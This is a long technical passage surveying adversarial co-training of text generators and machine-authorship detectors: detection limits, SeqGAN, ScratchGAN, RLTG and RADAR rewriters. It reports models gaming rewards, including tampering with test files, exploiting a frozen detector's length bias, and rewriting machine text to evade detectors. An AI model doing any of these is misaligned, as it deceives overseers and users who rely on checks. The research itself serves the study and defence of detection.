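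### Where gains for both could come from

The best-supported argument is that the generator can improve because a detector's scores show which text it produces too often. The ratio D*/(1 − D*) equals p_human/p_generator, so the generator should multiply each article's probability by exactly this ratio to match the human probability. In the toy case, the ratio is 0.75 for A and 2 for B, which changes the generator's probability from 0.8 to 0.6 for A and from 0.2 to 0.4 for B.

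That calculation assumes a perfect detector, but a weak one can also help. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, study detectors that examine passages of k tokens. A detector's advantage, α, is the share of the model's passages it flags minus the share of human passages it flags. They divide a document into k-token passages, multiply the model's probability for each flagged passage by e^−α, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. They prove that for documents of n tokens, this reduces the KL divergence of human text from the model by at least α²n/(4k). If an article in the toy case counts as a single token, a detector that flags A has an advantage of 0.2. One correction lowers the generator's share of A from 0.80 to about 0.77 and the divergence from 0.105 to 0.068, a reduction of 0.037 compared with the guaranteed 0.01.

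The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that a generator needs a detector. Its main theorem is that minimising the ordinary next-token loss already produces a model whose output no detector below a given size can tell from human text, k tokens at a time. The proof concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind current language models, and assumes that training finds the minimum. If something similar holds in practice, a detector can help the generator only where ordinary training did not reach the minimum, or where a later step moved the text away from human writing, as truncated sampling did by removing the tail of Grover's distribution.

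de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, make the comparison with ordinary training precise. If the reward for a text were exactly p_human/p_generator, learning from rewards would give the same average update as ordinary training on human text. They suggest that a learned reward may nevertheless be better, because a detector can generalise to texts that the training data do not contain. Their own generator, which learned to write news sentences from a detector's rewards alone, performed about as well as an ordinary language model. That was an achievement for the method at the time, but it is not evidence that the learned reward has an advantage.

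The usual argument that the game improves the detector is that the generator supplies examples near the decision boundary. A detector learns little from articles it already classifies with confidence, and a generator trained to fool it will produce the articles that are hardest for it to classify. This argument assumes that the hard examples still differ from human writing. When the toy generator reaches 0.6 and 0.4, its output matches human writing, so its articles are as hard to classify as possible and the detector learns nothing from their labels.

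Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, prove a version of this limit for a related task. Their classifier sorts real images into classes, such as the ten digits, and has one additional class for generated images. If the generator matches the real images perfectly, the additional class does not improve the sorting. If the generator instead fills the gaps between the classes, the classifier learns to put its boundaries in those gaps, where mistakes are rare. A generator designed on this principle gave better results than earlier methods on three image benchmarks. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) argues in response that filling all the gaps is unrealistic and that an imperfect generator is enough, provided some of its output falls between the classes. Both papers find that the most useful generator for a classifier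 is not the most convincing one. This applies to news detectors only by analogy, since they have to separate generated articles from human-written ones rather than sort the human-written ones into classes.

The last argument is that each model's task gets harder as the model improves. The first section gave Li and colleagues' version of this argument for the detector. For the generator, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe a "natural curriculum" in which it explores new kinds of text as the detector's signal improves. Goodfellow and colleagues point to an earlier method where the difficulty doesn't rise this way. In noise-contrastive estimation, a model learns to tell real data from a fixed source of noise, and its learning slows dramatically once it has the data even roughly right, because the noise is then too easy to tell from the data.

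In the toy case, a detector that starts with no rule has to learn from labelled articles which type is suspicious. It needs about a quarter as many articles to distinguish the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 from chance as it does for the difference between 0.7 and 0.6. A detector trained against the crude generator first can therefore learn the rule from fewer articles and keep it. This works only if the later generator has a milder form of the same fault. If it has a different fault instead, what the detector learned earlier is of no use. The argument also assumes that the two models improve at similar rates. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, early in training, a detector can reject everything the generator produces so confidently that the generator gets almost no signal to learn from.

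### The ceiling on any detector

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of articles. In the toy case it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at first, and 0.1 after the generator's move. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives (1 − TV)/2 as the lowest possible error rate for equal numbers of human and machine articles. This gives error rates of 40% and 45%, which match the accuracies of 60% and 55% above. This minimum is zero only when TV is 1, meaning no article could have come from both sources.

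Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turn the distance into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The TV limit applies to any set of articles, including those a detector flags, so the detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, which lies inside a square with sides of length 1. The limit keeps the curve out of a triangular corner of the square. Two of the triangle's sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

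A TV of 0.5 limits AUROC to 0.875, and a TV of 0.2 limits it to 0.68. The strict standard from the first section, catching 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human texts, requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Even the best detector may not reach the upper limit on AUROC. In the toy case, the move lowers the limit from 0.68 to 0.595, but the best AUROC any detector can achieve falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues claim only that for every human distribution there is some machine distribution for which a detector reaches the limit.

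The formula is a theorem, but the conclusion that detection will become harder assumes that more capable models produce text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the true distance between distributions over whole texts, and offer two indirect tests. In artificial three-token sequences, where they could calculate the distance exactly, it fell as the model grew. For GPT-2, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, and the larger models' output was again closer to human text. This result is weak evidence because such coarse groups hide most of the differences a detector could use. Truncated sampling also made GPT-2's text both more sensible and easier to detect, which is evidence against a simple link between quality and distance.

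*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls detection "a transient phenomenon" that will last only until machine text is close enough to human text. Successful co-training would hasten the end of detection, because it trains the generator to match the distribution of human text.

### Many articles from one source

The ceiling applies to a single observation, which can contain more than one article. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) considers a social media account whose posts all come from a person or all from a machine. If the posts are independent, the distance between the human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, even if single posts are very similar. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post.

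In the toy case, the detector can simply count the articles of type A. After the generator's move, 100 articles from a human source contain 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. From the machine they contain 70, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A threshold of 65 lies about one standard deviation from each average, and a normal approximation puts the accuracy at about 85%. Similar calculations give the rest of this table:

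| Articles from one source | Generator at 0.8 and 0.2 (TV 0.2) | Generator at 0.7 and 0.3 (TV 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 25 | 87% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 85% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 98% |

If the distance between the distributions halves, the detector needs about four times as many articles to reach the same accuracy. Schnell considers the ceiling and this reply compatible, because the ceiling describes what happens as the distributions move closer together, while the reply describes how much evidence the remaining difference requires. The reply is encouraging for a newspaper's website or an account with years of posts, but it doesn't help an editor who has one article from an unknown sender.

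Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on passages from news stories and Wikipedia, and on machine-written continuations of them. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as the texts became longer. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% with one text to 97% with two from the same source. In theory, a second independent text would raise it only to about 81% if the scores followed bell curves, so something else in the set-up probably contributed.

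The calculation also assumes that the articles are independent and that the source publishes only machine text. Articles on the same subject repeat each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues derive a larger number of required articles for this case. Machine text can also be partly human-like. In *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), a human-like share α reduces the usable distance from TV to (1 − α)TV. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) similarly finds that detection needs the fewest sentences when there are no human-like passages. If people wrote half of the toy account's articles, the distance would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and 85% accuracy would take 400 articles instead of 100.

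A harder problem is that human writers differ from one another. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human or machine writing, since machine output changes with the model, its settings and later editing. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) shows how differences among human writers limit detection. The share of machine texts that a detector catches cannot exceed its highest false positive rate for any writer plus the total variation (TV) distance between the machine and the writer most similar to it. If that distance is 0.05 and no writer may face a false positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real distances.

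Suppose the toy case's human average of 0.6 comes from two reporters who write equally often, one producing A 80% of the time and the other 40%. The first writes exactly like the original generator, so no detector can tell them apart, however many articles it has. After the generator moves to 0.7, a rule that flags any source with more than 65 A's in 100 will wrongly flag this reporter almost every time. The 85% in the table is correct only if every human source produces A 60% of the time.

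Chakraborty and colleagues see the diversity of human writing as a reason for optimism, because a model would find it hard to imitate the whole population. Garland's point matters more to anyone who might be falsely accused, because the model only has to write like that one person.

The same mathematics applies to detecting falsehoods. If the detector sees only the text, a generator could in principle reach equilibrium by making its false articles read like true ones. A detector that also has evidence, such as the minutes of the council meeting, can check each article against it, and additional information cannot make the best possible detector worse. With complete evidence, a false article would never fit the record as a true one does, so the generator could reach equilibrium only by writing the truth. Real evidence has gaps, which a generator of false news can still exploit.

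## How a detector's verdict trains a text generator

Training a generator requires calculating which direction to change each of its millions or billions of weights to raise the detector's score. Calculus can do this for images, but for text the calculation stops at the sampled words, so researchers have had to find workarounds.

### Why the gradient stops at a sampled word

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, using the chain rule to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. These derivatives form the gradient. With an image generator, the calculation can continue from the detector into the generator's weights, because a pixel is a number. If a slightly brighter pixel would raise the detector's score, the gradient gives the weight changes that would make it brighter.

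Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN* that a slight change to a word probably doesn't correspond to any token in the dictionary. In the earlier example, a model that has written "The council voted to close the" gives "bridge" a probability of 0.30 and "school" 0.15. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "bridge" if the number is below 0.30 and "school" if it is between 0.30 and 0.45. With a draw of 0.12 it writes "bridge", and it would still do so if an update moved the probability to 0.29 or 0.31. The article and the detector's score don't change, so the derivative is zero. If the draw falls exactly on the boundary, the smallest update swaps the word and the score jumps, so there is no derivative. In both cases, backpropagation can't use the detector's score to work out how to adjust the generator.

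*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (2018) describes two ways to train a text generator using a detector's verdict. One replaces the sampled word with a continuous approximation, and the other treats the detector's score as a reward and trains the generator by policy gradient.

### A blend of words

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known way of drawing a word. Let π_i be the probability of word i. The program adds random noise g_i from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each log π_i and picks the word with the largest sum. This selects each word with exactly its probability π_i. The randomness now comes from noise that doesn't depend on the weights, but picking the largest sum is still a jump. Jang and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth function:

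y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

The result is a set of shares that add up to 1. Suppose the only candidates are "bridge" at 0.6 and "school" at 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 and 0.9. The sums are −0.31 and −0.02, so an ordinary draw would pick "school". The formula instead gives a blend of 57% "school" and 43% "bridge" when the temperature τ is 1, and 95% "school" when τ is 0.1. Inside a neural network each word is a list of numbers, so the detector can take the weighted average of the two lists as its input. Every step is now differentiable, so the gradient can pass from the detector to the generator.

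At a low temperature the blend is close to a real word, but the gradients vary wildly from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature, which gives steady gradients but a blend that resembles no real word, and lower it during training. They also offer a variant that passes the real word to the next part of the network and uses the blend only to calculate the gradient.

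The experiments that introduced the Gumbel-softmax method used images of handwritten digits. Kusner (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, proposed using it for adversarial training on sequences such as text. However, human articles contain no blended words, so a detector could learn to recognise the blending itself. The generator also needs access to the detector's internal calculations, which a closed commercial detector doesn't provide. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues explain that blending words gives a biased gradient with little noise, while using real words gives an unbiased gradient with a lot of noise. They report that methods using real words had been more successful.

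### Policy gradient

The noisy alternative leaves the words as they are. Let R(x) be the reward for text x, such as the detector's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. The generator's average reward is J = Σ p(x)R(x), summed over all possible texts. For a given detector, R(x) is a fixed number for each text, and only p(x) depends on the generator's weights. The gradient of p(x) equals p(x) times the gradient of log p(x), which turns the sum into an average over the generator's own samples:

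∇J = E[(R(x) − b) ∇log p(x)]

Here b is a baseline, usually the average reward. The update makes a sampled text more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below. Training the generator requires only a score from the detector, so the detector can be any program that returns one.

Take a generator with two equally likely sentences, a better one with reward 0.7 and a worse one with reward 0.2. It has one weight per sentence, and both start at zero. The baseline is the average reward, 0.45. Suppose the generator samples the better sentence:

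1. The reward exceeds the baseline by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25.
2. The gradient of the sentence's log probability is 0.5 for its own weight and −0.5 for the other weight.
3. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.125 and −0.125.
4. The better sentence's new probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.25), or about 0.56.

If the generator samples the worse sentence instead, the reward falls short by 0.25 and both gradients change sign, so the update is the same.

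The baseline makes the two updates agree. Without it (b = 0), sampling the better sentence would raise that sentence's probability to 0.67, but sampling the worse one would lower the better one's probability to 0.45, because any positive reward makes the sampled text more likely. The updates are still correct on average, but a single update can favor the worse sentence. In a real generator, which chooses among thousands of tokens hundreds of times per article, no baseline removes all of this noise. Jang and colleagues note that the noise grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample. On one of their digit tasks, the basic policy gradient ended with a loss of 73.1, compared with 59.0 for Gumbel-softmax.

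Another difficulty is that the detector gives one score to the whole text. The log probability of an article is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the formula applies the same reward to every token. When the detector rejects an article, training makes even its well-chosen words less likely.

### SeqGAN scores partial sentences

Yu and colleagues built SeqGAN to deal with both problems. It uses policy gradient. Because the detector scores only complete sentences, SeqGAN estimates a separate reward for each word by finishing the sentence several times and averaging the scores. After "The council voted to close the", for example, the generator might add "bridge" and sample three endings. If the detector scores the finished sentences 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, "bridge" gets a reward of 0.7. The drawback is that the generator must write many endings for every word it keeps.

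The generator was a recurrent neural network, and the detector was a convolutional one, which looks for groups of adjacent words that help distinguish real text from generated text. Yu and colleagues first trained the generator on real text by maximum likelihood and the detector on the generator's output. They then alternated between training the two. When the generator was updated many times for each detector update, it improved quickly at first, but the detector fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was steady when they trained the detector on new samples after every round of generator training.

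The SeqGAN paper tested generators on synthetic data from a known source, a second network with random weights. This network produced 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as the "real" training data. It was then used to score how improbable each generator's output was, with lower scores being better. Random tokens scored 10.310, a generator trained by ordinary likelihood 9.038, and SeqGAN 8.736. A generator trained by policy gradient with a fixed measure of word overlap, instead of a detector, scored 8.946.

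Seventy experts judged 60 classical Chinese quatrains, of which 20 were real, 20 came from SeqGAN and 20 came from the likelihood model. On average, they took the real poems for human work 60% of the time, SeqGAN's 54% and the likelihood model's 42%. Twenty poems per group is a small sample, and a quatrain has only twenty characters. The closest material to news was paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches. SeqGAN's output overlapped slightly more with real speeches than the likelihood model's did, but nobody rated those texts.

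### Quality bought with diversity

SeqGAN's success led to variants such as RankGAN, MaliGAN and LeakGAN, most of which had better reported scores on the same tests. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that these tests measured how good each text was but not whether the texts differed from each other, so a generator that repeated one good sentence forever would get a top score.

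Any language model can trade diversity for quality without a detector. The operator divides the model's raw scores for the next token by a temperature α, similar to the τ in Gumbel-softmax, before sampling. Values below 1 make probable words more probable. With α at 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. Caccia and colleagues ran their likelihood model on the SeqGAN test with the random network, where lower scores are better. At a temperature of 1 it scored 9.40, worse than SeqGAN's 8.74 and LeakGAN's 7.04. At 0.4 it scored 5.50, better than every adversarial model in the comparison. At 0.001 it scored 4.58 but produced practically the same sequence every time.

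A fair comparison therefore has to cover the whole range of temperatures. The team sampled from each model at many settings, plotted quality against diversity, and compared the models' quality at equal diversity. One of their datasets was EMNLP2017 News, a collection of single sentences from news articles. The table gives two of the measures at one setting per model. BLEU-5 compares a model's sequences of up to five words with those in real news, and a higher score is better. Self-BLEU-5 makes the same comparison with the model's other output, so a lower score means more variety.

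| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real training sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both measures but has less variety than SeqGAN at this setting, so a single row can't show which method is better. Across the full range of temperatures, likelihood training beat all the adversarial models at every level of diversity, even though Caccia and colleagues built their own version of SeqGAN with later improvements and searched 300 configurations of it, compared with a sixth as many for the likelihood model. The best adversarial runs had small learning rates and a lot of likelihood training beforehand, so adversarial training had changed them least. Variety dropped sharply as soon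 as adversarial training began.

All the measures in this comparison were automatic, and BLEU is a poor one. Real news scores lower on it than the likelihood model in the table, because reporters use uncommon phrases. When Caccia and colleagues tuned their model to match the BLEU score of real news, many of its sentences made little sense. The comparison was still fair in that it used the same measures for every model. It removed most of the evidence that training with a detector's verdict had made text generators better than ordinary training would have.

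### ScratchGAN learns from the detector alone

The best adversarial models stayed close to their starting point, which may have held them back. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues instead started their generator, ScratchGAN, from random weights, and it learned to write news sentences from rewards alone. At first its output was gibberish that any detector could reject, so a score for the complete sentence would have taught it nothing.

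ScratchGAN's detector reads a sentence from left to right and, after each word, estimates the probability that the text so far comes from a real sentence. The reward for a word is 2D − 1, where D is this estimate, so it lies between −1 and 1. Each word is also credited with the rewards of later words, which count for less the further away they are. A gibberish sentence with a plausible first few words can therefore still earn some reward for those words. This method takes much less computation than SeqGAN's, which samples endings for each partial sentence. To reduce the noise in the policy gradient, the researchers averaged over very large batches of sentences, which helped more than any other single change, and used a running average of past rewards as the baseline. They also used standard techniques to discourage the detector from memorising the training data.

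On EMNLP2017 News, the main measure was the Fréchet embedding distance. A separate network turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the measure compares the spread of these lists for real and generated sentences. A score of zero would be a perfect match. ScratchGAN scored 0.015, while a model similar to SeqGAN, also without likelihood training, scored 0.084. Fifty runs with different random starts gave nearly the same result, and none collapsed, which was unusual for adversarial training at the time.

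ScratchGAN did slightly better than the likelihood model on this distance, but much worse on perplexity, scoring 154 against 42. Random guessing would score 5,725. Likelihood training minimises perplexity, so the comparison favours the likelihood model, but a gap this wide shows that ScratchGAN gave far too little probability to many sentences that reporters had written. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues conclude that it gave up some grammatical consistency within a sentence for slightly better overall meaning. The corpus was also easy, with a vocabulary of 5,700 words and no sentence longer than 50 tokens, so a model that could write such sentences was still far from being able to write an article.

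### A news generator with a fake-news classifier in its reward

Mosallanezhad, Shu and Liu came closest to generating a news article with RLTG, the system described in *Generating Topic-Preserving Synthetic News*, first released as *Topic-Preserving Synthetic News Generation* (2020). They kept a pretrained GPT-2 for fluent language and trained a second, much smaller network to choose each next word from GPT-2's most probable suggestions. They present the system as a way to produce material for research on detection.

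The reward for a text has three equally weighted parts:

R = topic similarity + BLEU + (1 − C)

Topic similarity compares GPT-2's internal representation of the text with that of the opening words, BLEU measures overlap with the news in the training data, and C is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is fake news. The small network learns by Q-learning, a method related to policy gradient. It estimates the total future reward for each candidate word and picks the word with the highest estimate, so it also needs no gradient through the text.

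The classifier learned to detect false news from true and false stories assessed by the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop, and it was right 81% of the time. It doesn't check stories against evidence, so the third part of the reward can only push the text towards the style of true news, whatever the text claims. Mosallanezhad and colleagues trained the classifier first and kept it fixed while they trained the generator, whereas co-training would update both.

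| System | Topic similarity (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) | ROUGE-L (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLTG | 0.342 | 14.8 | 28.4% |
| Grover | 0.313 | 15.3 | 27.3% |
| SeqGAN | 0.301 | 17.4 | 21.5% |
| GPT-2 steered by the classifier's gradient (PPLM) | 0.254 | 21.8 | 18.6% |
| GPT-2 with further training on the same news | 0.241 | 19.8 | 24.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.176 | 22.3 | 23.1% |
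| The small network without GPT-2 | 0.153 | 30.4 | 17.2% |

RLTG leads on all three measures, narrowly over Grover and clearly over plain GPT-2. But two of the measures are hardly independent of the training. Topic similarity is part of the reward, and ROUGE-L, much like BLEU, counts word sequences shared with real news. In the bottom row, the same method without GPT-2 came last on all three measures, which shows how much the system depends on its pretrained model.

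RLTG stayed on topic better than its baselines, but its experiments don't show that a detector's verdict improved its writing. During training, the classifier became less likely to label the output fake, as expected, since the generator was rewarded for that. But varying the classifier's weight in the reward between 0 and 1 barely changed ROUGE-L, whereas varying BLEU's weight made a larger difference. The experiments used no outside detector. People also rated 75 articles, 25 each from RLTG, Grover and human writers, on scales from 1 to 3. One RLTG text that starts with a friend's pregnancy and ends with anaesthesia for a man with diabetes still averaged 2.00.

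### What pretrained models changed

SeqGAN had to learn to write from small collections, such as 16,394 Chinese quatrains or 11,092 paragraphs of Obama's speeches. A current language model writes fluently before adversarial training begins, so the detector's reward only has to adjust it. *Language GANs Falling Short* found that the best runs changed the generator least. Developers now routinely keep changes small by using very small learning rates and methods that limit each step.

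Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which RADAR-2023 uses for its rewriter, is a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can profitably change the probability of a sampled token. It usually trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the limit, but instead of training a second network, it uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the two sentences with rewards of 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

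Rewards of 0.07 and 0.02 would produce the same advantages. This helps when a detector rejects nearly everything, because the generator still learns which of its attempts was the least bad. But a meaningless difference between two scores can also look as important as a real one. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies this conversion of scores into advantages as the main difficulty once a learned detector supplies the rewards.

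The KL penalty limits the total distance travelled. The generator maximises

E[R(x)] − β · KL(current generator, original generator)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, repeated updates against an unchanging detector would push the better of the two sentences towards a probability of 1. With β at 0.5, the optimum is at 0.73, because any further gain in reward would cost more in divergence. The penalty also protects against a detector's blind spots. If a detector happens to give a high score to nonsense, the original model will have found that nonsense very improbable, and the penalty for writing it will be large.

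Not every loop turns the verdict into a number. RADAR-2026 gives its generator written feedback instead.

### Learned detectors as rewards for current models

Several groups have recently gone back to training language models against a detector that learns alongside them. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a small model to imitate a larger one. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, use a single model as both generator and detector. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a detector with an automatic check of correctness. All three report gains, but none of them worked with news:

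| Work and task | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, chat answers | GPT-4o's scores | 50.0 | 52.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, school mathematics problems | Answer key | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Damani and colleagues, repairing programs | Software tests | 50% | 65% |
| Damani and colleagues, stories | GPT-5.5, share preferred to a human story | 2% | 22% |
| Damani and colleagues, number puzzles | Software tests | 20% | 60% |

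How much of each gain came from the detector differs from case to case.

Distillation means training a small "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a large "teacher". When the teacher is a commercial system such as GPT-5-Chat, the student's developers see only its answers, and they usually train the student directly on those. Chi and colleagues add a detector that compares the teacher's and student's answers to the same prompt and learns to score the teacher's higher. Both answers are machine-written. The detector's loss is −log σ(D(teacher) − D(student)), where σ converts the difference in scores to a probability. The student is trained with GRPO, using the detector's scores as rewards.

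For the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, ordinary training on the teacher's answers raised the score GPT-4o gave it from 50.0 to 50.6, and adversarial training raised it to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. Human judges also favored the adversarially trained student, preferring it more than half the time and its rival less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons. The student's answers also grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, longer than the teacher's, and the added length may explain some of the preference.

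The most useful experiment on co-training is a control in which Chi and colleagues trained a detector on the output of an unchanging student, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen detector's bias towards long answers and writing up to 1,300 tokens. This did not happen when the detector kept learning. A detector that adapts can stop rewarding a trick once it becomes common. However, the student and detector had to be well matched. Doubling the detector's size made the student slightly worse, and adversarial training was no better than ordinary training if the detector had no preliminary training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the reward depends on which of the student's answers the detector has learned from, and keeps reusing some comparisons to make the reward more stable.

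Wu and colleagues use one model as both generator and detector. As the generator, it sees a few real examples, such as mathematics problems with solutions, and writes a new one. As the detector, it labels an example "Real" or "Fake", and the score is the probability it gives to "Real" divided by the total probability it gives to the two labels. Training alternates between improving the labelling and improving the writing. The idea is that learning to recognise good examples and learning to write them should support each other.

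Updating both the writing and the labelling raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics to 72.7%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary training on the same problems. Updating only the writing gave 70.6% and updating only the labelling gave 69.8%, so doing both seems to have added about two points to the better of these results. Each figure has a stated uncertainty of more than one point. The gain over the original model was five points on science questions and under three on programming problems, with larger uncertainties. Wu and colleagues measured whether the model solved problems, and did not directly measure whether its text improved.

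At the start, the detector gave real and generated examples almost the same score, 0.99. After one round, it scored real examples above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2, and the generator never caught up. The generator kept learning because the researchers standardised the rewards within each batch, as GRPO does. The training was useful even though it came nowhere near the theoretical equilibrium, which fits the earlier argument that the gains come before equilibrium.

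**A verdict that counts only for correct answers.** Damani and colleagues start from tasks where a program, the verifier, can check the answer. Training on the verifier's reward alone produces correct answers that people may not want. Asked to repair a faulty program, a model learned to discard it and write a new one. The researchers therefore multiply two rewards:

R = V · D

V is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is one of the human demonstrations. A wrong answer gets zero reward, however human it looks. If the second factor were log D instead of D, a correct answer would get less than a wrong one, because log D is always negative.

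Most of the accuracy in the table comes from the verifier. Training on V alone repaired as many programs as training on the combined reward, while training on D alone did not improve accuracy. Adding the detector made the model's repairs about as small as those of human programmers. In the story task, the verifier was another language model that compared each story with a human one. Training on its verdict alone won slightly more comparisons than the combined reward, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories. With the detector, the stories stayed varied and closer to human ones. Ranking the generators by win rate alone would therefore favor the less varied one, much as the early tests favored repetitive generators.

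The number puzzles tested whether the model would cheat, since it had to submit the file of tests along with its solution and could earn the reward by tampering with the tests. Training on the verifier alone led to tampering almost every time. Adding a KL penalty, the usual remedy, left the rate above 96% at every strength tried. With the detector, the rate was about 1%; tampering began to spread early in training but then disappeared, presumably because the detector had learned to associate it with the model. Damani and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the KL penalty works token by token, and a tampered file can consist of ordinary tokens, while the detector judges the whole answer. The detector worked even though a tenth of the demonstrations, which came from another language model, contained the same cheating.

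In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the detector relied on length when it was given complete stories, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when the detector received only short summaries of plot, style and tone. News articles also vary in length and format, so they would give a detector the same easy clues. The team says that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

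The verifier, V, can be a program that tests a repaired program in seconds, but for an article about a council vote, V would have to establish whether the council really voted that way. Without that check, the reward reduces to the detector's verdict, D, and the generator learns to write like a reporter whether or not the story is true.

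## Training a rewriter against a detector of machine authorship

Many authorship detectors that work well on a language model's own text fail once another model has reworded it. Hu and colleagues built RADAR-2023 to remove this weakness by training a detector against a rewriter that rewords machine text to pass as human. Two related systems, OUTFOX and GREATER, apply the same idea with different attackers. All three systems detect machine-written text but do not check whether it is true.

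### How RADAR-2023 trains its two models

The training uses three models. The source model writes the original machine texts and is not updated during training. The rewriter starts as T5-large, a general model for turning one text into another. The detector starts as RoBERTa-large, the model OpenAI had used to build its best detector of GPT-2's output.

Before training, the source model receives the first 30 tokens of each of 160,000 human-written web documents and continues each one, up to a length of 200 tokens (about 140 words). Because the human and machine versions share an opening, the detector can't easily use their subject to tell them apart. Hu and colleagues made the test texts in the same way, so their results apply to texts the length of a short news item, not a full article.

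The rewriter goes first in each pass. Its reward for a rewording is D, the detector's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the text. Hu and colleagues rescale the rewards across the batch, as GRPO does, then update the rewriter with PPO, adding a small bonus for variety.

This objective doesn't compare the rewording with the original text and has no KL penalty, so a rewriter could in principle get a higher reward by changing what the text reports. That hardly matters for training an authorship detector, but it matters for any claim that the rewriter has become better at rewording.

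The detector then learns from all three kinds of text, with the loss

L = −log D(human) − λ log(1 − D(original)) − λ log(1 − D(rewritten))

averaged over the batch. Every human document comes with two machine texts, the original and its rewording. The default weight λ of 0.5 makes up for this, so that the human and machine classes have equal influence. Suppose the detector gives a human text a score of 0.8, the original machine text 0.3 and its rewording 0.6:

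| Text | Score D | Loss before weighting | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Original machine | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Total | | | | 0.86 |

The rewritten text has a quarter of the total weight but accounts for over half of the loss, because the detector classified it as human-written. If the next update lowers the text's score to 0.3 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, its contribution falls to 0.18 and the total loss to 0.58. The same rewording then earns half as much reward as before, which encourages the rewriter to try other changes.

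When the detector's AUROC on held-out documents stops improving, Hu and colleagues keep the detector and rewriter from the pass where it was highest. In their published algorithm, the held-out set contains human texts and original machine texts, but no reworded ones. The choice therefore favours detectors that do well on unaltered text, and no step selects the best rewriter.

### Results after rewording

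Hu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight source models, which had about 3 to 7 billion parameters each. They tested each detector on text from its own source model, so the scores below are averages over the eight detectors. The human texts came from four datasets: news articles (XSum), encyclopedia passages, short stories, and essays by non-native speakers of English. XSum tests authorship here, because its texts are labeled as human or machine, although Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of fake-news detection. The outside rewriter was GPT-3.5-Turbo.

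| Detector | Four datasets, unaltered | Four datasets, outside rewriter | XSum, unaltered | XSum, outside rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
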